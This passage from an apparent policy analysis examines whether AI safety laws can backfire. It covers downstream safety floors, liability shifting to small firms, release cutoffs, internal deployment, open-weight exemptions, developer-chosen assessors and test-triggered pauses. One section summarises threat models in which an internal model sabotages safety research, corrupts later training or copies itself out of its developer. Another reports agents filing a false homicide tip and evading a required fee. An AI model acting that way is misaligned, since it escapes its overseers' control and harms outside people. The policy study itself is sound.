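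Changing the contract in the worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the companies agree on a fixed fee once the model exists and divide the gain from the deal equally. The downstream company now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.50. A model with a safety level of 0.25 earns the developer a fee of 0.25, or 0.1875 after costs, while a model with no safety work earns only 0.125. The developer therefore keeps supplying 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.75, which no downstream floor can lower.

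So a safety rule is most likely to backfire when a developer's income doesn't depend much on how safe its own contribution is. Customers can reduce this risk by demanding a discount on less safe models, but they have less power to do so when they can't tell which model is safer or have already built their product around one.

Another assumption is that the downstream company can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. The company can add clinical tests, but Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East that it cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the original model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that no company in the chain fully understands how the system works. If regulators can detect inherited weaknesses, a downstream company that cannot fix them will refuse to buy the model, which gives the developer a reason to fix them. If regulators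 cannot detect these weaknesses, the product may pass its tests despite them, and the outcome could be worse than the game predicts.

The game also assumes that companies obey the floor and that adapting a model never makes it less safe. In practice, a regulator has to measure many separate hazards, and Laufer and colleagues note that later training can weaken a model's safeguards.

The market also does not reward every kind of safety. A hospital will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers build a weapon. If developers would do almost nothing about such a risk without a law, a weak rule cannot displace much voluntary effort. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. Both models are therefore more informative about ordinary product failures than about the disasters that the frontier AI laws target.

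### Which real rules resemble a downstream floor?

Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". None of the four frontier AI laws fits the harmful case. California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois put their duties on the upstream developer but set no minimum level of safety. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and companies that build applications.

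The EU comes closer to a safety floor that binds only the downstream company when that company builds a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, on a model without systemic risk. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the product will have to meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management. The model's developer faces no comparable safety requirements, only the documentation and copyright duties that cover every general-purpose model. The documentation may still help the downstream company compare models and demand a better one.

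Rules for particular industries can have a similar effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that professional users such as banks and investment firms have their own compliance duties. A bank must meet them even if its model's developer has none. American medical-device rules likewise put the main burden on the device's manufacturer. New York City's law on hiring algorithms also binds the employer instead of the model's developer, but it requires an audit, not a minimum level of safety.

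Nobody has measured how safe the products would be without these requirements, so it is unclear whether any of them is weak in the game's sense. A strict medical standard could be well above the level of safety the market would provide, and then the lemma rules out backfiring.

A developer also has less reason to cut back on safety if the rule covers just one of many industries that use the same model. Suppose the developer serves ten equal industries and its safety costs are ten times as high, so that it again supplies 0.25 with no rule. If one industry has a floor, the developer cuts back only when that floor is above 0.4875, and then only to 0.225. Final safety in the other nine industries falls from 0.50 to 0.475, so most of this small loss falls on people the rule was not meant to cover.

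### Hazardous work at firms that cannot pay

Liability can also fall on only one company in a chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that isn't liable is likely to spend too little on preventing it. The company that is liable may also not have enough money to pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes companies that lawyers call "judgment-proof" because they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. A company with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than $5 million in a lawsuit, even if it causes $100 million in harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the harm.

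Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. A large company that would have to pay in full saves $2 million a year in expected damages, so it buys the safeguard. A contractor with $5 million in assets can't pay more than that, so it would save only $100,000 a year and doesn't buy the safeguard.

The large company can exploit this difference by hiring the contractor. If it does the work itself, it pays $200,000 for the safeguard and $1 million in expected damages. If it hires the contractor, the price has to cover only the contractor's own expected loss of $150,000 (3 percent of $5 million). Other costs are the same either way. Hiring the contractor therefore saves the large company $1.05 million a year, as long as victims cannot sue it. Expected harm rises from $1 million to $3 million a year.

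This still might not be a perverse response, because without liability the large company would have had no financial reason to buy the safeguard, and expected harm would have been $3 million anyway. Liability increases expected harm only if the contractor is more dangerous than the large company would have been without liability. For instance, if inexperienced workers raised the chance of an accident to 4 percent, expected harm would be $4 million.

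Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this kind of shift in the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to move the work elsewhere or close before victims sue. They compared growth in the number of small corporations across industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazard, and estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

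Ringleb and Wiggins linked the entry of small corporations into risky industries to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s, and the timing fits their explanation. But hazardous industries may have attracted small firms for other reasons, such as new technology or cheaper labor. Ringleb and Wiggins also counted companies instead of illnesses, so their study is observational evidence that firms reorganized, but it doesn't show whether more workers got sick than would have without the liability.

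A later article, *Liability and organizational choice*, challenged the idea that companies always gain by hiring firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Such firms take less care and cause more accidents, and the company that hired them may bear some of the cost. In the example, the large company would save money by keeping the work and buying the safeguard if courts made it cover the contractor's $95 million shortfall in more than about 37 percent of cases.

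### Could AI liability have the same effect?

A large AI developer could leave the riskiest uses of its model to small companies. A startup might adapt the model to search for security flaws or give medical advice, and anyone harmed might have a claim only against the startup. The startup could make a dangerous change cheaply, as the removal of Llama 2's safety training showed.

Some AI companies already have few assets and large potential liabilities. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services that can give the same bad advice to thousands of people. The companies that run them are often young with limited funds, and they frequently limit their liability by contract. This fits Shavell's theory, but it does not show that large developers moved the work to small companies to avoid lawsuits, because new companies are usually small whatever the liability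 rules are.

The law can make such a shift less attractive by keeping the upstream developer liable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to makers of defective components and software. A general-purpose model inside another company's product could count as a component, so a victim might be able to sue the model's developer as well. But in Tsoy's model, a developer that becomes liable for accidents can recover the cost through its fees, so the added liability might have less effect than it seems to.

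Rules that shift responsibility to whoever changes a model could have the opposite effect. The EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider. This makes sense if the modification created the danger, but the new provider may have little money and may be unable to fix a flaw that was already in the model. For general-purpose models, the Commission generally treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, so most small modifiers have no provider duties. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the company that controls each layer of a system should be liable for that layer, even if someone else is recorded as the system's owner.

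A developer would also gain less from moving the work to a contractor when it comes to the largest disasters, because it might be unable to pay for those anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages. A developer with $10 billion in assets would lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $10 billion one, so liability alone would give it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster, even if it did all the work itself.

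## Do rules triggered by release or by a start date move risk out of their reach?

Sometimes they do. People may act before a duty begins, as North Carolina landowners did when they cut down pines before a protected woodpecker could move in. They may also stick to a form of an activity that the rule doesn't cover, as power companies did when they kept running old coal boilers because stricter air rules applied only to new ones. An AI developer could rush to release a model before a law takes effect, or reserve it for its own staff because releasing it would bring extra duties. Nobody has shown that a developer has done either because of a safety law.

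### Trees cut before the woodpeckers arrived

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming a protected animal, and federal officials count damage to its habitat as harm. The rule restricts a landowner only once the animal lives on the land. Before the animal arrives, an owner may lawfully cut down a forest that would suit it, which removes its reason to settle there.

The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Keeping 200 acres of mature pine could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

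In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether this led owners to cut their trees early. They followed 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each. They estimated how the chance of cutting changed with the number of colonies, adjusting for the trees' age, value and species and for how productive the land was.

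| Age of the trees | Chance of cutting, no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of cutting, 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger, on average, than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael thought a few owners had probably made large changes, since the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. Ben Cone, a landowner who fought the government over the birds, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

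The study estimated that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres, which could have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The low figure comes from the 5-mile count, where the effect was not statistically significant.

The law also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and the researchers could not estimate how much habitat that saved. In the Sandhills, the region with the most birds, about 84 colonies lived on private land in the early 1980s, and early cutting may have destroyed enough habitat for another 21 to 67. To offset that loss, the law would have had to save the habitat of a quarter to four-fifths of those 84 colonies. The researchers observed early cutting, but it is unknown whether the law left the woodpecker worse off.

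Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands. List, Margolis and Osgood's *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* estimated that the act sped up land development by about a year.

A later study, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), found little sign of early cutting in a survey of 530 North Carolina forest owners covering 1993 to 1997. The survey had less information about the trees, which could have hidden an effect. The government had also relaxed its enforcement by then. From 1995, it let owners in the Sandhills avoid restrictions for any new woodpeckers if they protected the ones they already had, so they had less to gain from cutting early.

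*The Cost of Species Protection* (Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the Endangered Species Act had affected building permits nationwide. This is compatible with the timber studies, because a national average for construction could easily miss what happened in pine forests near one species of bird. But it suggests that landowners don't generally respond to the act by destroying habitat early.

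The woodpecker rule had no fixed starting date for any one owner. AI laws have start dates that are announced in advance, so the draining of North Carolina's wetlands is a closer parallel. In 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter drainage rules, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite in their 2003 study. Some of those owners would have drained their land later anyway, so for them the proposal changed only the timing.

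### Old boilers and the Clean Air Act

In 1977 Congress required companies to equip new large coal boilers with costly devices to remove sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs and causes acid rain. The program, called New Source Review, exempted existing boilers unless their owners substantially modified them. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of service, but more than 40 percent of those running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

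Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the federal rule, adjusting for their characteristics and for other sulfur rules. Exempt boilers ran about 800 more hours a year and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year. A yearly difference of that size adds up over time. If 1.8 percent of one group and 0.3 percent of another closed each year, 58 percent of the first and 91 percent of the second would still be running after 30 years.

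The researchers estimated that the exemption accounted for 1.6 million of the 5.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide that the boilers they studied emitted in 1998, though they called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate compares the actual law with a stricter one that covered old boilers. It doesn't show a perverse response, which would require more pollution under the law than with no law at all.

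Suppose that, with no rule, a company would run an old boiler for 10 more years at 100 tons of emissions a year, then replace it with a new one that emits 60. Over 40 years the total would be 2,800 tons. A rule that exempts the old boiler cuts the new one's emissions to 10 tons a year, but makes the new one so expensive that the company keeps the old one for an extra 15 years. The total falls slightly, to 2,650 tons. If the company waits an extra 20 years, the total rises to 3,100. The rule increases total emissions only if it delays replacement by more than about 17 years, but the exemption adds emissions in either case, because a rule that covered the old boiler from the start would cut the total to 400 tons.

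*Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that companies invested less in old plants when they risked losing the exemption. The limit on modifications, meant to stop companies from quietly rebuilding old plants, may therefore also have discouraged them from improving those plants.

California's SB 53 has a similar trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. It could avoid a new report by making changes in small steps. But a report costs far less than a sulfur scrubber, so the developer has little reason to put off useful improvements.

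### Europe's extra time for older models

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gives providers until August 2, 2027, to comply for any general-purpose model they placed on the market before August 2, 2025. A provider that released a model on August 1, 2025, therefore got two more years to comply than one that released a model on August 3. The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first of those years, which reduced the benefit of the extra time.

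No developer appears to have said that the cutoff affected a release date, and no study seems to have tested whether it did. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late for the extra time. If the company valued the extra time highly, it had a strong reason to release the model a week earlier, although the model may not have been ready. Researchers could test for a rush by comparing the number of releases in the weeks before the cutoff with the number in the weeks after it and at other times of year. The result would be uncertain, because developers release models so often that a few launches in July could be a coincidence.

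The cutoff may have more influence on what developers call a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that its original provider trains further still counts as the same model, as long as the training builds on the same large pre-training run. A provider could therefore keep improving a model it first sold in July 2025 and argue that the improved version also has until 2027 to comply. This argument is based on the wording, and nobody has shown that a provider kept an old base model for this reason.

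Exempt AI models also tend to go out of use sooner than exempt boilers. A company can run a boiler for 50 years, but competition usually forces developers to replace a leading model within months.

### Why a duty on release can lengthen internal use

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. A model that only employees use therefore needs no public transparency report. Such a duty makes release more expensive without changing the cost of internal use.

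Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing a model but lose $48 million because rivals would use it to catch up. With no rule, it would release the model and gain $2 million. If a law required $5 million of work before release, the developer would keep the model to itself.

SB 53 is unlikely to change many decisions in this way, because it lets developers put the required information in the system card, the safety report that leading companies already publish with a new model. A law that required months of testing or official approval before release would create a much stronger incentive.

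Developers have reasons other than safety laws to delay a release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, when none of these laws existed, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, with SB 53 in force. Two models can't show a trend, but GPT-4 shows that long internal use can happen without a safety law. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because such models would help their competitors.

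### What can go wrong inside the company

An internal model may have more access and fewer safeguards than the version customers get. It may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or reach the files that make up other models. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Delaney and colleagues describe three main ways this could cause serious harm. A model or a malicious employee could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of later models. An employee could use the model to develop a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The model could also copy itself out of the company, or an employee could copy it, and the developer could then no longer control who used it. The Hugging Face hack, which began inside OpenAI's own tests, shows that a model can harm outsiders without a public release.

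Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems in a model that a company uses only internally. When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and journalists find flaws that its own staff missed. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal use brings no such outside scrutiny, so regulators depend on what the company tells them.

### What the laws require for internal use

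The state laws also cover models that stay inside the company. A large developer's framework must address the risk that such a model gets around human oversight.

| Law | Duties for a model used only internally | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework covers internal use; confidential risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; incident reports | Public transparency report |
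| New York RAISE Act | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Public transparency report |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Probably risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports, though lawyers dispute how far the act applies | Clear coverage; under the code of practice, a detailed report on the model |

The periodic summaries are California's main answer to the gap. They are due on a schedule, so a developer cannot avoid them by postponing a release. They are also confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly. A developer that keeps a model internal therefore still has to inform the state, but not the public.

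Kwon and Casper criticize the summaries for giving the state conclusions without the underlying test data or an independent way to check them. They add that a model can change a great deal between reports. For example, a developer might assess a model in January, then train it on company code and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the developer treats each change as minor, the state may not learn of any of them until the next summary. The framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word.

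The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter than California's law because the regulator could refuse the schedule a developer proposes for sending summaries. In California, a developer can choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state in writing, so it could send two summaries a year instead of four.

Both laws require frameworks and risk summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An investor-funded laboratory with less revenue could therefore avoid both the public report and the main rules for internal use by using its model only internally.

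European coverage is less certain, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question. The act's scope clause covers general-purpose models placed on the market, which seems to leave out a model that never leaves the company. But Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, a step that the act defines to include a company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models in regular internal use, since companies usually connect them to other tools. The recital exempts some purely internal processes but says the duties should always cover models with systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so a court or the Commission would have to settle the question.

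Even if the act applies to an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The code of practice requires the detailed report only when a provider places a model on the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. It thought wider access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

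Anthropic's explanation concerned misuse and did not mention the cost of complying with a law. Limiting access probably did not reduce its legal duties in California. If Mythos Preview was above SB 53's compute threshold, giving it to partners for their own use would count as deployment and require a public report, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview anyway.

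The federal reaction could have given developers a stronger reason to hold models back. The White House considered requiring developers to show that models with serious security implications were safe before release, according to CSIS, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. On June 12 the government also barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. A developer that expects the government to restrict a model after release has less to gain from releasing it.

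### When does delay protect the public?

Holding a model back can make people safer. Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems. If its partners could fix many of them before attackers had a similar tool, the limited release prevented harm that a general release would have caused. A developer can also shut down an internal model more easily than one that thousands of businesses rely on.

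Delaying a release does not by itself add internal risk, since staff usually keep using a model after its release. Suppose internal use carries 10 units of risk a month and public use would add 5. Delaying the release by a month avoids those 5 units. But if outside users would find flaws, and fixing them would cut the internal risk from 10 to 4, total monthly risk would fall from 10 to 9 after release. Each month of delay would then add one unit.

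A rule that delays release therefore increases harm only if the added danger from internal use is greater than the harm the public avoids. That could happen if a company used its secret lead to build more powerful models with little outside scrutiny. It seems less likely if independent testers examine the model during the delay. No study has measured both effects, so the claim that release rules increase total risk by prolonging internal use is supported only by argument.

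### Do open-weight exemptions encourage releases that nobody can recall?

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw the copies, fix them remotely or stop people from removing the safeguards. If an exemption led a developer to publish a dangerous model instead of selling access to it, the damage could be permanent.

The EU's AI Act has a narrow exemption of this kind. A provider that publishes a model under a free and open-source license does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the most dangerous ones should not qualify. It could still cover a capable model trained with less compute than the EU's threshold, unless the Commission designates that model as a systemic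 risk.

The exemption is also worth little compared with what a developer would give up to get it. Suppose the documentation costs $300,000 and selling access to the model would earn $5 million. Publishing the files to avoid the paperwork would leave the developer $4.7 million worse off. Only a developer that expected to earn less than $300,000 from access would change its plans, and its model would probably not be among the most capable.

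Developers were publishing open-weight models before the act became law. Meta released Llama 2 a year earlier, in July 2023, under a license that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Under the Commission's later guidelines, such a restriction disqualifies a license from the exemption, so Meta had other reasons to publish the model, such as attracting outside programmers to its technology.

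SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification, so a developer that publishes a frontier model must publish the same report as one that sells access. The incident-reporting rule may still favor publication. A company that runs a model on its own servers may discover an incident in its records of customer use, but one that publishes the weights can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it will have fewer incidents to report. That benefit is probably too small to decide whether a company publishes a model, but it means the state would learn least about incidents involving models that nobody can recall.

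## Which proposed AI rules are most exposed?

The most exposed idea under discussion is a rule that would halt a developer's work whenever its own tests reveal a danger, because the developer could avoid the halt by testing less. The main federal bill of 2026 is less exposed, but it would let the largest developers choose who assesses them. In an experiment in India, auditors often hid pollution when the factories they audited had chosen and paid them. None of the bills discussed here has become law, so predictions of how AI developers would respond rest on reasoning about incentives or on parallels from other industries.

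### Four questions for any proposed rule

Anyone can screen a proposed rule by asking four questions about its text:

1. What is the cheapest lawful response? Look for actions close to the regulated one that the rule leaves alone.
2. Would that response raise the targeted harm above its level with no rule? If it only reduces the rule's benefit, the rule is weak but not perverse.
3. Could a regulator see the response?
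4. How fast could someone repair the rule? An agency can sometimes rewrite a regulation within months, while a legislature may take years.

A rough formula combines the answers:

**added harm = share of firms that respond × extra harm per year if all did × (years to notice + years to repair)**

Suppose a rule would add 50 units of harm a year if every firm responded to it, but only a fifth do, so it adds 10. If officials take one year to notice the problem and another to repair the rule, the added harm totals 20 units. If the repair takes nine years, the total is 100. The Commerce Department revised its chip limits about a year after Nvidia designed around them, while California took more than nine years to close the gap in its plastic bag law.

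### The federal bill and its hired assessors

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their Great American AI Act (GAAIA) as a discussion draft for comment on June 4, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would make every large frontier developer hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its protections against catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On July 23, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

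The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), limits the licensed assessments to "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period must hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. As under SB 53, an investor-funded laboratory with almost no sales would escape both duties.

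Licensed assessors would have a broader job than the auditors in Illinois. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would also have to assess models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

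But the developer chooses the assessor, and the bill's section on assessors doesn't stop the developer from replacing one it finds too strict. Suppose an assessor makes $3 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report creates a 40 percent chance of losing the client, the assessor's expected loss is $6 million. If a falsely favorable report creates a 5 percent chance of losing a license worth $60 million, the expected loss is $3 million. An assessor that cared only about money would write the favorable report unless the chance of losing its license rose above 10 percent.

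The bill also protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This gives assessors one less reason to be strict, but without the protection, few organizations might be willing to take the job, because a single disaster could bankrupt them.

### What happened when Gujarat changed how auditors were paid

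The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it for two years, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

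Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. Independent teams measured again and found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly only under the new one, which suggests the problem was their incentives rather than their competence.

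The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The table compares these changes with the closest provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

| Gujarat's new system | FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors to factories | Developer chooses among licensed assessors |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | Conflict-of-interest rules left to the Commerce Department |
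| Independent teams repeated a random sample of measurements | Commerce may order another assessment to check the findings |
| Bonus for accuracy in the second year | Commerce must revoke a license if it finds that the assessor missed inadequate safeguards |

The experiment had no group of factories without audits, so it doesn't show that hired auditors made pollution worse than no auditors would have. A false report increases pollution only if it leads someone to relax, such as an inspector who skips a factory because its audit was clean. The experiment provides direct evidence of false reports, but the claim that AI assessors would behave the same way, and leave the public in more danger than having no assessors, rests on argument.

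Assessors of AI models would also be harder to check than pollution auditors. A second team can measure the dust from a chimney again, but deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe takes judgment, so a second assessor could disagree without proving that the first had been dishonest.

Supporters reply that the alternative is worse. A member of Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed assessors, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that outsiders now rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. Trahan's office argues that private assessors can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The comparison with Europe also helps their case. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU lets manufacturers declare their own products compliant, while GAAIA would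 require an independent assessment. Even a somewhat lenient assessor could catch problems that a company's own declaration would leave out.

The Commerce Department could fix some of the bill's weaknesses by regulation, since the bill requires it to set conflict-of-interest rules for assessors and minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the bill to capable models trained with less computation.

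The bill has little time left, because bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but what they will do about AI is still unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

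### Pauses that depend on test results

Suppose a law pauses work on any model that answers at least 50 of 100 questions correctly on a test of weapons knowledge, and a pause would cost one developer $200 million. Its model gets 60 right with software tools and several attempts at each question, but 42 with one attempt and no tools. If the law doesn't specify how to run the test, the developer can save $200 million by choosing the second method.

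A developer could also take advantage of chance. If a model has a 52 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it will score below 50 about 31 percent of the time. If the developer may run three versions of the test with fresh questions and report only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below 50 rises to 67 percent. A developer whose model scored 46 in March might also delay the next test until after it released the model.

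These responses add danger only if the developer would have acted more safely without the law. If it still runs the harder test privately and fixes what it finds, the law achieves nothing but does no harm. The danger grows if the developer skips a test it would otherwise have run and misses a problem it would have fixed. Companies have the same reason to avoid looking for other hazards, but here the penalty for finding one is much larger.

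Nobody has observed an AI developer choosing easier tests to avoid a legal pause. Anthropic estimated its research speed-up at just below its own threshold of 2. That estimate relied heavily on judgment, but nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the figure to avoid a pause. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Developers therefore don't always avoid finding safety problems, at least when they can decide how long to pause.

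Supporters of mandatory pauses can answer that a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants. A mandatory pause rule can also require independent testers to use the strongest known methods, which would leave the developer less room to choose an easy test.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Act has no automatic pause and the Secretary could use any evidence, so a low score on an easy test would protect a developer less than it would under an automatic rule. The developer would still have reason to show the assessor as little as possible, although the bill requires timely access and makes assessors report any material limits on what they could see.

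Anthropic circulated a competing draft in October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but only a federal court could block a model, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The court would have to find that a disaster as large as those SB 53 covers (more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in losses) was foreseeable and imminent. Making a block harder to obtain gives developers less reason to avoid testing, but it also gives the public less protection, because a developer could lawfully keep selling a model whose danger was serious but not yet imminent.

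The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53, so it should be compared with the protections it would replace. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

Senate negotiators have also considered a federal power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

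### Government testing and strict liability

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest of these bills to a licensing system. As introduced, it would forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

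The most likely perverse response is that developers would use models internally for longer before releasing them, an argument also made about other duties tied to release. Supporters have a good reply to the concern about easy tests, because the government would run the program and developers couldn't choose a lenient assessor.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the same month, would let people sue AI developers under product-liability law. For some unreasonably dangerous defects, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Large developers might then leave risky uses to small firms that could not pay damages. Researchers have found signs of this shift in older hazardous industries, but for AI it is only a hypothesis.

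Strict liability has an advantage over rules that punish developers for what they know. A developer must pay for a defect whether or not it knew about it, so skipping a test doesn't protect it from that claim, and finding the defect early could save it money. Supporters can also reply that large developers would remain liable for defects in their own models, even when a smaller firm sold the final product.

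### Two proposals in California

The monitoring duty in OpenAI's suggested amendments to SB 53 covers only attacks that could expose another party's confidential information. A developer with a limited budget might concentrate on those attacks and watch less for everything else. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia and avoided a required fee for public data on a state website. Neither incident clearly falls under this duty, because neither appears to have compromised confidential information.

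Such a shift would be perverse only if the monitoring a developer gave up would have prevented more harm than the new monitoring did. That seems unlikely, and the concern rests on argument rather than evidence. Supporters of a narrow definition can reply that it spares officials many trivial reports, and that systems built to catch hacking will often detect other odd behavior. OpenAI made the request ten days before California's legislative session ended, and no such amendment appears to have passed.

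In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An executive order generally can't impose new duties on private companies by itself, so this order's exposure depends on what the agencies propose and what existing law lets them require.

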